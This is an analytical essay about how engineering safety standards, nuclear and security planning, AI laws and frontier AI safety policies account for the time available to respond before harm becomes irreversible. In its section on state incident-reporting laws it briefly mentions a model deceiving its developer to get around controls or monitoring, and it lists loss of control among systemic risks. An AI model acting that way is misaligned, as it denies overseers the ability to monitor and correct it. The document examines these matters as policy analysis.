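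Tests can also overstate controllability, because volunteers on a test track expect something to happen, unlike a driver on the way home from work. A carmaker also saves money when a hazard is rated easier to control. Rating the strong steering pull C1 instead of C2, for example, would lower the requirement from ASIL C to ASIL B. This doesn't show that analysts usually get the class wrong, but an error of one class is easy to make, and it always changes the ASIL when severity and exposure are at their highest.

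### What happens when automation removes the driver

A controllability rating assumes that someone is driving. Under ISO 26262, analysts picture a driver who is fit to drive, has a license and obeys the law. Automation weakens this assumption even in cars that still have a steering wheel.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied a system that continuously steers a car to keep it in its lane. They found that the same hazard can have different ASILs depending on the malfunction and the level of automation. They also treated driver disengagement as foreseeable misuse, particularly at Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road.

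A small share of inattentive drivers can change the rating. Suppose 95% of attentive drivers can correct a lane-centering fault, but only 40% of those who are looking away can. If everyone is attentive, the fault is C2. Once about one driver in eleven is looking away, the overall share who can correct it drops below 90% and the fault becomes C3. Drivers are more likely to stop watching as the system becomes more reliable, so a carmaker that makes faults rarer could also make each one harder to control.

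In a car without a driver, analysts will give most serious malfunctions a C3, apart from those that other road users can easily avoid. This cautious approach leads to strict requirements. But when nearly every hazard has the same controllability rating, only severity and exposure distinguish one hazard from another. A fault that leaves a remote operator or a backup computer ten seconds to stop the car can then rank the same as one that leaves no time to respond, unless the analysis covers those safeguards separately.

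The standards for AI do little to change this. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, builds on ISO 26262. Developers of an AI component start from safety requirements derived from the analysis of the whole vehicle, so an optimistic controllability rating in that analysis carries over to the component.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI in safety systems more generally. It classifies an AI system by how it is used and by whether existing methods are adequate to establish that the technology is safe. For example, an AI system might make automatic decisions within a safety-related system or only help engineers develop one. The classification by use resembles the American military's categories of control, but it does not depend on whether anyone has time to intervene. The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

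The draft of ISO 12100 mentions AI that changes its own behavior, adding "unintended self-evolving behaviour" to the reasons a machine might malfunction. But the avoidance factors still describe a person standing near a machine, with reflexes, room to escape and experience of how the machine works. That experience may not protect a worker if the machine's behavior has changed since they learned to use it.

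## How do engineers and security planners check that a response will come in time?

A controllability rating gives the share of people who would avoid harm, but not how many seconds they have. Carmakers, chemical plants, nuclear regulators and security planners also measure time directly. They compare the time before something goes wrong with the time a response takes, as the response margin does. They differ in when they start timing and in how much spare time they want before they count a response as protection.

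### Fault intervals in vehicles

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, defines the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) as the shortest time from a fault in a vehicle's electronics to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Two consecutive intervals must together fit within the FTTI. The fault detection time interval runs from the fault until the car's monitoring finds it, and the fault reaction time interval runs from then until the car is in a safe state.

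*FTTI* (2024), a guide for engineers, uses the example of a car that accelerates when it shouldn't, with an FTTI of 500 milliseconds. Suppose a chip checks the motor every 100 milliseconds and cuts the power after three bad readings in a row, so that one stray reading does not stop the car. In the worst case, the fault begins just after a check and the third bad reading comes 300 milliseconds later. If cutting the power takes another 150 milliseconds, the total is 450 and the design passes. With a check every 200 milliseconds, the total would be 750 and the design would fail. The engineers could then cut the power after a single bad reading, which would bring the total down to 350, but stray readings would stop the car more often.

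Makers of such chips pass the same condition on to their customers. Texas Instruments (2024) tells carmakers that the frequency of each check must be consistent with the FTTI.

The FTTI ends at the hazardous event, here the unwanted acceleration, not at a crash. The driver may still be able to brake, but the controllability class already accounts for that. The FTTI is therefore usually shorter than the irreversibility window for an injury.

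Engineers can record exactly when a fault begins, but they rely on subjective judgment to decide when the hazardous event begins, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). If one team considered the acceleration hazardous after 500 milliseconds and another after 400, only the first team would pass the 450-millisecond design. The standard also requires engineers to divide the interval among the system's parts, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) found that the standard gives very little guidance on how to do so.

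### Process safety time in refineries and chemical plants

IEC 61511 covers automatic safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, such as a valve that shuts when a vessel overheats. Engineers who apply it use the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* follows a related standard, IEC 61508, in defining this as the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event if the safety function does not operate. The safety system should be fast enough to prevent that event even in the worst conditions.

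Part of that time passes before the safety system starts to respond. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, divides process safety time into the time the process takes to reach the trip point, which triggers the safety system, and the time left for the response. In one case, a water spray cools a refinery steam line. If the spray fails, the pipe wall exceeds its design temperature in 6 minutes 56 seconds. The steam reaches the trip point after 44 seconds, and the engineers added a five-minute delay after that, which leaves 1 minute 12 seconds for the safety system to work.

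The delay uses up most of the available time. The reason for waiting, according to PTQ, was that losing the steam could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns elsewhere in the refinery.

*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) discusses a common rule of thumb that a safety system should respond within half the process safety time. Dearden says the 50% figure appears to be a judgment about how cautious to be. The rule works only if everyone agrees on when the response starts. For the steam line, half the process safety time would be 3 minutes 28 seconds, but a system that took 3 minutes to respond after the delay would finish almost 2 minutes too late.

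Engineers often disagree about what their timing terms mean. The *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety consultancy, reports that the committee behind IEC 61511 is replacing the term "process safety time" with "maximum equipment response time" because people have distorted the older term's meaning in practice.

### When an operator's response to an alarm counts

Many plants also rely on a person who hears an alarm and acts. Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a company may claim that an ordinary safety alarm and the operator's response together reduce a risk by a factor of up to 10. To claim more, the company has to treat the alarm, the operator and the equipment as a full safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. In both cases the alarm needs closer management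 than general alarms do, for example in documentation, training and testing.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises plants to set alarm levels so that operators have enough time to finish their response before conditions get worse.

Suppose a storage tank's level control fails once in 10 years, and the liquid then rises 2 centimeters a minute. An alarm sounds when the liquid is 60 centimeters below the rim, which gives the operator 30 minutes to do a 15-minute job that prevents an overflow. If the operator succeeds nine times out of ten, the tank overflows once in 100 years. If the alarm sounded at 20 centimeters below the rim, the operator would have only 10 minutes, which is too short even for an operator who hears the alarm immediately. The tank would overflow once in 10 years, as often as it would without an alarm, so engineers would give the alarm no credit for reducing the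 risk.

Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* advises against counting a second alarm in most cases, because the same operator has to respond to both alarms through the same control screen. Counting it would lower the estimated risk tenfold again, to one overflow in 1,000 years. The paper makes an exception for a separate person with a separate sensor, such as a truck driver who can close the truck's own valve.

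People make mistakes even when they have plenty of time, and *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that safety practitioners struggle to decide how much credit to give an alarm. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) defends the human response because a person can recognize a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. That is an advantage in a plant like the refinery above, where a shutdown can itself cause damage.

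### The first half hour of a nuclear accident

Nuclear regulators generally don't rely on operators to act in the first minutes of an accident. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, sets this period at about 30 minutes. If a fault needs a response sooner than that, the safety systems should start and work without human help.

Suppose a reactor's operators must start a backup pump within 35 minutes of an alarm. Simulator tests show that they need 12 minutes to work out what has happened and eight minutes to start the pump, so they finish after 20 minutes. But safety analysts must assume that the operators begin the eight-minute task no earlier than minute 30, which means they finish at minute 38, three minutes too late. The designers therefore need an automatic pump, or enough cooling water to postpone the deadline. If the extra water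 moved the deadline to 50 minutes, the plan would pass with 12 minutes to spare. If the operators needed 40 minutes for the diagnosis, the analysts would use 40 minutes instead of 30.

ONR calls the 30-minute period a design principle, and it is not based on a measurement of how long operators need. People are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. Under the rule, designers must install systems that can cope until the operators have had time to think.

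The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, gives example minimum times before a safety analysis can count on human action: 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. Western European regulators also use 30 minutes, but they start counting at the event that causes the accident, whereas Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts when the operators receive a signal. If the signal took 10 minutes to appear, an analysis under the British rule could not count on human action until 40 minutes after the event.

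Operators may start a safety system during the first 30 minutes, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is working correctly. The guide also allows credit for responses in less than 30 minutes when the situation is simple, such as when a crane driver who is already controlling a load sees a clear fault and only has to stop the crane.

The rule applies to design basis analysis, which checks whether a plant can withstand a set list of accidents. In probabilistic analysis, which estimates how often accidents will happen, ONR wants a best estimate of the timing, so the 20-minute response could count. This is sensible because a designer deciding how much cooling water to provide should assume that people will respond slowly, but the same assumption would distort an estimate of how often the reactor will overheat.

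### Timely detection of intruders

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) presents the principle of timely detection, which physical security planners at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States use to protect nuclear sites. Guards can interrupt a thief or saboteur only if they respond in less time than the intruder still needs after the first alarm. A response can come too late because the alarm sounds late, the barriers delay the intruder too little, or the guards are slow.

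The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's route at which an alarm would still give the guards enough time to respond. After that point, the remaining delay is shorter than the response time.

Planners can find the latest point at which an alarm still gives guards enough time by working backward from the end of the thief's route. In an example from *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory training module, the guards need 100 seconds to respond. The thief takes 60 seconds to free the target from its tie-downs, then 50 seconds to leave the building, cross the grounds and get over the fence. An alarm when the thief starts freeing the target leaves 110 seconds, which is enough, but an alarm once the target is free leaves only 50.

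The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one sensor detects the intruder at or before the critical detection point. If the sensors work independently, with detection probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₖ at that point, the probability of interruption is

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₖ).

Here is an invented example in which a thief enters a museum whose guards need 100 seconds to respond.

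| Sensor | Chance of detecting the thief | Time the thief still needs | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden wall | 50% | 160 seconds | Yes |
| Side door | 80% | 120 seconds | Yes (critical detection point) |
| Display case | 99% | 60 seconds | No |
| Exit | 95% | 20 seconds | No |

The chance of interruption is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 90%. The chance that some sensor detects the thief is 99.995%. Most of the difference comes from the display case, where the alarm gives the guards 40 seconds less than they need.

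The museum could fit thicker glass that takes 50 seconds longer to break. The thief would then need 110 seconds after setting off the display-case alarm, so that alarm would give the guards enough time to respond, and the chance of interruption would rise to 99.9%. If the museum instead kept the old glass and the guards slowed to 130 seconds, only the sensor on the garden wall would give them enough time, and the chance would fall to 50%.

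Guards can interrupt a thief and still fail to stop him, so Sandia National Laboratories (2015) multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards then gain control of the intruder. If the museum's original system has a 90% chance of interrupting the thief, and the guards gain control in 80% of those cases, the system works 72% of the time.

The sharp cutoff at the critical detection point is also a simplification, because guards do not take exactly 100 seconds every time. Suppose the guards' response time and the thief's remaining time are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 20 and 15 seconds respectively. The guards would then arrive in time after about 79% of alarms at the side door, and the overall chance of interruption would fall from 90% to about 82%.

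Analysts have made such calculations for decades. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* describes a version that ran on programmable pocket calculators. More recently, in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023) simulated attacks along many routes and let the critical detection point move as the times varied. Tsvetkov simulates the guards and the intruders separately, then calculates how often the guards would take longer than the intruders.

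The results can be no more accurate than the times and probabilities used to calculate them. Sandia takes detection probabilities from performance tests, but ORNL also accepts expert judgment and warns that calculated results can look more accurate than the data support.

### How the IAEA sets deadlines for detecting diversion

The IAEA also inspects nuclear material to check that governments are not diverting it from peaceful use to weapons. It bases its deadlines for detecting a diversion on the conversion time, the time a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2022 IAEA *Safeguards Glossary* estimates this time assuming that the country has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the bomb's other parts. The estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

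Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the agency's standard detection goals from an earlier edition. The table lists them beside the 2022 conversion times. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
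| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The monthly goal for highly enriched uranium was still in force in late 2025, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025). The IAEA now tailors inspections to each country. Its older rules already allowed longer intervals where it had concluded that a country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

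Cochran was puzzled that the detection goal for metal was a month when the agency itself estimated that conversion would take 7 to 10 days. If detection takes the full month, even 10 days gives a response margin of only 0.33, without counting any time to respond. Cochran also argued that both periods were far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council.

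Every goal in the table is at least as long as the longest conversion time for its material, so the goals leave no dependable time for a response. But inspections are also meant to deter. A government that diverts material at a random moment between monthly inspections faces the next inspection about two weeks later on average, and might be caught before its bomb is ready. The goals are therefore more useful for discouraging diversion than for guaranteeing that anyone could stop it.

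Inspectors can also lose access altogether. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November 2026, about 17 months later, the IAEA still could not verify what had become of the uranium. The conversion times may be too short for Iran, since they assume working facilities and the strikes damaged or destroyed several. But inspectors can't rely much on that extra time, because they don't know what Iran may have rebuilt.

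### Time-based security for computers

The security writer Winn Schwartau applied similar reasoning to computer networks in the 1999 book *Time Based Security*. Schwartau's rule is

P > D + R,

where P is the time that the protection holds an attacker off, D is the time needed to detect the attack and R is the time needed to react.

Suppose an attacker breaks into a company's network at nine in the evening and needs six hours to find and copy the customer records. Monitoring software raises an alert at eleven, and a technician on duty disconnects the server an hour later. Detection and reaction take three hours, so the company saves most of the records. If nobody reads the alert until eight the next morning, detection takes eleven hours instead of two, and the attacker has already copied the records.

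The company could hire a night shift, or it could slow the attacker down. If copying takes five of the six hours, limiting outgoing traffic to a tenth of its speed would raise P to 51 hours. The staff could then deal with the alert in the morning.

P is the hardest of the three to measure. A safe maker can time how long a drill takes to get through a door, but an unknown software flaw or a stolen password can reduce an attacker's delay to almost nothing. When P is zero, the system is exposed for D + R. A company can still try to shorten that time, even if it can't show that its response will be fast enough.

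### Why late detection earns no credit

In FMEA, a better detection rating always lowers the risk priority number. Most of these time-based methods count detection only if enough time remains afterward to respond. In the museum example, raising the display-case sensor's chance of detection from 50% to 99% would leave the chance of interruption at 90%. Thicker glass or faster guards would help, because the guards have too little time to respond after that sensor goes off.

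A fixed cutoff is easy to check, and it stops designers from relying on optimistic guesses about how fast people will act. But when the available time is close to the cutoff, a small error can change the result. With the alarm 30 centimeters below the rim, the operator has exactly the 15 minutes the job takes, so a small error in the estimated filling speed decides whether the alarm gets a tenfold credit or none. ONR therefore recommends testing whether small, foreseeable delays would change the result, and wants a margin for uncertainty when a plant claims an early response. The alternative is to calculate the chance of arriving in time, which was 82% in the museum example, but this requires data on how much the times vary.

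## Do ISO's risk-management standards and AI laws ask how fast harm arrives?

Engineers who design brakes or refinery valves have to show that a response fits within a measured time. Developers of general-purpose AI mostly work with general risk-management standards, newer AI standards, and AI laws in Europe and the United States. Several of these mention speed or reversibility, usually as something to consider early in an assessment. When a company estimates a risk or decides whether to accept it, the rules tend to focus on probability, severity and the model's capabilities.

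### "Time-related factors" in ISO 31000

ISO 31000 is an international risk-management standard for any organization and any kind of risk. ISO (2018) lists "time-related factors" among the things an organization should consider when it sets criteria for judging risks, identifies risks and analyzes them. In the list for analysis, the item is "time-related factors and volatility", alongside likelihood, consequences and the effectiveness of existing controls.

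The word "should" makes this a recommendation, and the standard doesn't specify which factors. They could include how fast harm develops, how long it lasts or how far in the future it is. A company that wrote "within five years" beside each risk could reasonably claim to have followed the recommendation.

The criteria matter most, because an organization compares its analysis with them to decide where to act. Suppose a waterworks requires its directors to approve any risk that could do permanent harm before staff can respond. An analyst finds that chlorine from a leaking tank would reach a school in 10 minutes, while evacuating the school takes 25. The risk must then go to the directors. Without that criterion, the analyst might report both times without affecting the decision.

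ISO 31000 is guidance, and ISO does not allow its use for certification, so companies cannot be denied ISO 31000 certification for ignoring how fast harm arrives. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2024.

Its companion, IEC 31010, describes techniques that an organization can choose from, including the risk matrix, failure mode analysis and business impact analysis. The risk matrix doesn't require an organization to consider time, but business impact analysis does, because it covers how long the organization can manage without an activity and how quickly it must restore that activity. For example, a hospital laboratory might be able to send urgent samples elsewhere for eight hours before patients suffer. If restoring its computers takes five hours, the laboratory can do so in time if staff notice the failure immediately, but not if they notice it four hours later.

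### Velocity in company risk management

COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations, is more specific. In its 2017 framework for managing risk across a company, it suggests ranking risks by criteria that include velocity (how quickly a risk affects the company), persistence (how long the effect lasts) and recovery (the company's capacity to return to acceptable performance).

COSO's earlier guide, *Risk Assessment in Practice* (2012), includes a sample 1-to-5 scale for speed of onset. Harm that arrives almost instantly, with little or no warning, scores 5, and harm that takes a year or more scores 1. A pan fire would therefore score 5 and a slowly leaking fuel tank 1, even though the tank can have the worse response margin.

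The guide also suggests rating vulnerability, which includes how well prepared a company is to respond. Using both ratings would describe the tank better, since a long gap between inspections is a form of poor preparation. But two ranks from 1 to 5, unlike two durations, don't show whether the company can respond in the time available.

### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. According to the OECD (2026), it is intended for use alongside ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific advice to that standard's clauses. A company that follows both therefore gets ISO 31000's recommendation to consider time-related factors.

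ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. Its risk-assessment clause requires an organization to assess the potential consequences of each risk and, where applicable, its realistic likelihood. The clause does not list speed or reversibility, though a company can include them in its own criteria.

A third standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers assessments of how an AI system could affect people and society. Its advice on when to perform these assessments concerns the stages of a system's life, not how fast the system could do harm.

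The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to measuring a response in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The framework recommends safety metrics that reflect, among other things, "response times for AI system failures", and a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. However, it defines risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, and it advises organizations to prioritize risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. A hospital could follow this advice and know that its staff need 20 minutes to shut down a faulty AI system, but not use that figure to decide the system's priority.

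Europe's standards bodies are drafting a standard to support the EU's AI Act. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists "two key components" of risk, the probability of harm and its severity. The definition of risk, which also appears in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, has a note that counts "the possibility to avoid or limit the harm" as part of probability. Machinery standards treat avoidance the same way.

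Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that wrongly stops 200 payments a year. Caseworkers review every case within five days and restore 180 of the payments before rent is due, so 20 households miss their rent. If a hiring freeze lengthens reviews to three weeks and staff restore only 50 in time, 150 households miss their rent. The system makes the same number of mistakes, but the probability of harm is 7.5 times as high. An estimate that follows the note therefore has to account for how quickly people respond.

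The document is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, lists a public comment period that ended on November 11, 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), and iTeh Standards gives March 30, 2027 as the publication date. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

### Reversibility in the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including screening job applicants and sorting emergency patients by urgency. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers adding a use to the list, Article 7 requires it to weigh several criteria, including how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" and whether a person can override the system's decision.

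This requirement applies to the Commission when it decides what the law should cover, so a company assessing its own system doesn't have to score reversibility under Article 7.

The reversibility criterion also does little to distinguish between harms. Article 7 does not allow the Commission to treat outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, and a use must threaten one of these same harms before the Commission can add it to the list. A discriminatory rejection that an employer corrects the next day would therefore fall into the same category as a fatal mistake in an emergency room. The rule stops companies from dismissing serious harm as fixable, but it also obscures large differences in how fixable that harm is.

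Article 14 requires systems on the high-risk list to be designed so that people can oversee them, where appropriate with a "stop" button or something similar. It doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to notice a problem and use the button.

### How speed drops out of the EU Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant to cover the most advanced models on the EU market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a voluntary way for developers to comply with these rules. The Commission published it in July 2025.

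Appendix 1.2.2 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists six "contributing characteristics" of systemic risks. One is "high velocity", meaning the risk "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations". Another is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers permanent changes and lasting ones that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. The velocity wording describes something close to a response margin below 1, because it compares the speed of the harm with the speed of the countermeasures.

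A developer then has to take each risk through three main steps:

| Step | What the developer must do | Role of speed and reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (Measure 2.1) | List possible risks and analyze their relevant characteristics | Two of the six contributing characteristics |
| Estimation (Measure 3.4) | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Background information, with no estimate of their own |
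| Acceptance (Measure 4.1) | Compare the risk with tiers based on the model's capabilities, plus a safety margin | Background information, with no rule for using it |

Even in the first step, speed has little effect on how developers treat the best-known risks. They must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters considered the six characteristics when they chose these four, so developers don't have to weigh them again. High velocity could help justify adding a fifth risk, but it isn't used to rank the first four. Under the Code, developers interpret the characteristics in light of probability and severity when in doubt.

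Most of the information about time can be lost in the second step. The Code's examples of an acceptable estimate include a single label such as "moderate", a matrix cell that combines "unlikely" with "high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

Suppose a developer identifies two ways criminals could misuse its new model. They could use it for invoice fraud, with losses building up over six months while banks learn to recognize the pattern, or to write a self-spreading program that erases hospital records within an hour. The developer estimates that each has a 1 to 2% chance of causing 500 million to 1 billion euros in damage. Both estimates satisfy Measure 3.4 and look identical, even though faster reporting by banks would help a lot against the fraud, while hardly anything done after the first hour would help the hospitals.

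The Code lets a developer record the difference. It allows "other adequate formats" for estimates and requires developers to use what they learned while identifying the risk. They also have to write scenarios and model how each risk could lead to harm, and a good scenario would include a timeline. But a developer can meet the written requirements without comparing the time available with the time needed to respond.

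In the third step, the tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities. Developers may add risk estimates or "other suitable metrics", which could include a response time. Starting with capabilities makes sense because a developer can test whether a model finds software flaws, whereas the probability of a catastrophe is largely a matter of judgment. The speed of harm also matters less if the developer keeps a dangerous model off the market than if people are already using it, when a safeguard could fail and someone would have to respond.

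### What the safety margin could recover

The safety margin is the most promising place to reintroduce time. It must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for possible changes in the sources of the risk, errors in the assessment, and failures of the safeguards. The Code's example of a changing source is a model that becomes more capable after the assessment.

A developer could turn this into a calculation. Suppose it measures hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model that reaches 60 needs stronger safeguards. The tests may underestimate the model by 5 points. Better tools add about 2 points a month, and the developer repeats the tests every three months, so the model could gain another 6 points between tests. A margin of 11 points would cover both, so the developer would start work on the safeguards when the model scores 49.

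But if the safeguards take four months to build, the model could gain 8 more points in the meantime. The margin should then be 19 points, and work should start at a score of 41. A developer whose model scores 45 would not need to start yet under the first calculation, but is already late once the build time is included.

The Code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, which would help in calculating a response margin. If a developer expects such a model in six months and needs nine months to prepare the safeguards for the next tier, its response margin is 6/9, or 0.67. The Code requires a general description of the safeguards, but it does not require developers to compare the forecast with the time they need to prepare them.

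These calculations show whether safeguards will be ready before a dangerous capability arrives, but not whether anyone could stop an attack that has already begun. To account for that, a developer could set a wider margin where a failed safeguard would lead to fast or permanent harm, such as the erased hospital records, than where it would lead to slow fraud. This would fit the requirement that the margin be appropriate for the risk. However, the Code gives no formula for the size of the margin, so two developers could set very different margins for the same danger and both claim to comply.

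### What the reporting deadlines measure

AI laws set exact time limits mainly for reporting incidents. The EU Code has four deadlines that depend on the kind of harm, while California, New York and Illinois each have a general deadline and a shorter one for emergencies.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Developer learns that its model was involved |
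| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer determines that it happened or has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
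| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Developer discovers the risk |

The terms for California come from the copy of its law on the legal website Counsel Stack, those for New York from the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and those for Illinois from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

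As of December 2026, only some of these deadlines apply. The developers that signed the EU Code are using it. California enacted its law on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and it has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of the RAISE Act. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but its requirements for published safety frameworks and outside audits begin a year later.

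All the deadlines start when the developer learns something, so they exclude the time it takes to detect an incident. California's law gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, though an analysis for the State Assembly described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. If a developer took three months to notice an incident, its report would already be more than two months late under the analysis's version, but the law would still give it 15 days.

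If thieves copy a model's parameters on March 1 and the developer finds out on April 10, the EU Code gives the developer until April 15 to report the theft, 45 days after it happened. The copying may have taken only a few hours. The developer can meet the reporting deadline even though its chance to prevent the theft ended in March.

The three state laws wouldn't require a report at that point. Under their shared definition, the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone uses the stolen model to injure a person on June 1 and the developer learns of it on June 3, the report is due on June 6 in New York and Illinois and on June 18 in California.

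Loss of control over a model also counts only if it has caused death or injury, and another category requires harm from a catastrophic risk. Only the remaining category can require a report before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't extend reporting to other events that haven't yet caused harm.

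The EU's shortest deadline has a similar limitation. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. By the time a disruption fits that description, it is too late to prevent or undo it, although there may still be time to protect other power stations or hospitals.

The best argument for these deadlines is that a report that comes too late for the first victim can shorten detection time for everyone else. New York's lawmakers wrote that timely reporting keeps authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and their law lets the state office that receives a report pass it to other agencies. If an attack hits one hospital on Monday and forty more the following week, a report on Thursday could help the forty. But if it hits all of them within an hour, a 72-hour deadline makes no difference.

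The laws set no time limit for stopping the harm. Under the EU Code, a developer's first report must describe what it has done or plans to do about the incident. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident could therefore continue for a year while the developer met every deadline.

A single legal limit on response time would be hard to write. One hour might be more than enough to cut off a customer who is running a cyberattack through a developer's servers, but it might be impossible to withdraw a model in that time once thousands of people have downloaded it. Lawmakers could instead require each developer to set time limits for particular dangers and justify them, much as nuclear and chemical plants must justify the time they allow for a response.

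The state laws already contain part of such a system. In New York, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to follow it. Morrison Foerster describes the same penalty in Illinois. If a developer promised in its framework to cut off dangerous users within an hour, taking a day could violate the law. A developer can avoid that risk by leaving out the deadline, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

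## How do AI developers' safety policies treat speed and reversibility?

AI laws in Europe and the United States set no time limit for stopping a harm, so a lot depends on developers' own rules. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These policies mostly base decisions on what a model can do. Speed and reversibility matter mainly when a developer chooses which dangers to cover and how far ahead of a dangerous capability to start preparing.

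### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, deals with "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests closely for a capability and prepares safeguards against it only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way in which the capability would lead to severe harm.
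2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would be large enough to meet the definition above.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The fifth criterion is a yes-or-no test, and either condition is enough. If a risk meets the other four criteria, the result is as follows:

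| | People feel the harm immediately | The harm unfolds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| No feasible remedy | Tracked | Tracked |
| Feasible remedy | Tracked | Not tracked |

A cyberattack that shut down a continent's banks for a week would pass, even if engineers later restored every account. A poison that built up in people's bodies over ten years would also pass if doctors had no treatment for it. AI-written fraud that cost hundreds of billions of dollars over five years would not pass if banks could stop it and repay the victims.

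This is a sensible way to decide what to prepare for in advance, because waiting is safer when a harm is both slow and repairable. But slow harms can still leave too little time to respond. The fuel tank leaking toward a well had the worst response margin of the early examples because inspectors came so rarely. A repairable harm may also continue for years because nobody notices it. OpenAI could count a remedy as "feasible" only if people would know in time that they needed it, but that condition isn't explicit in the criterion.

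The test also treats all risks that pass it alike. An attack that gives defenders ten minutes to respond and one that gives them ten days could both count as instantaneous or irremediable. The test considers how quickly people feel the harm after the outcome occurs, but not the time between onset and outcome, when a response might do the most good.

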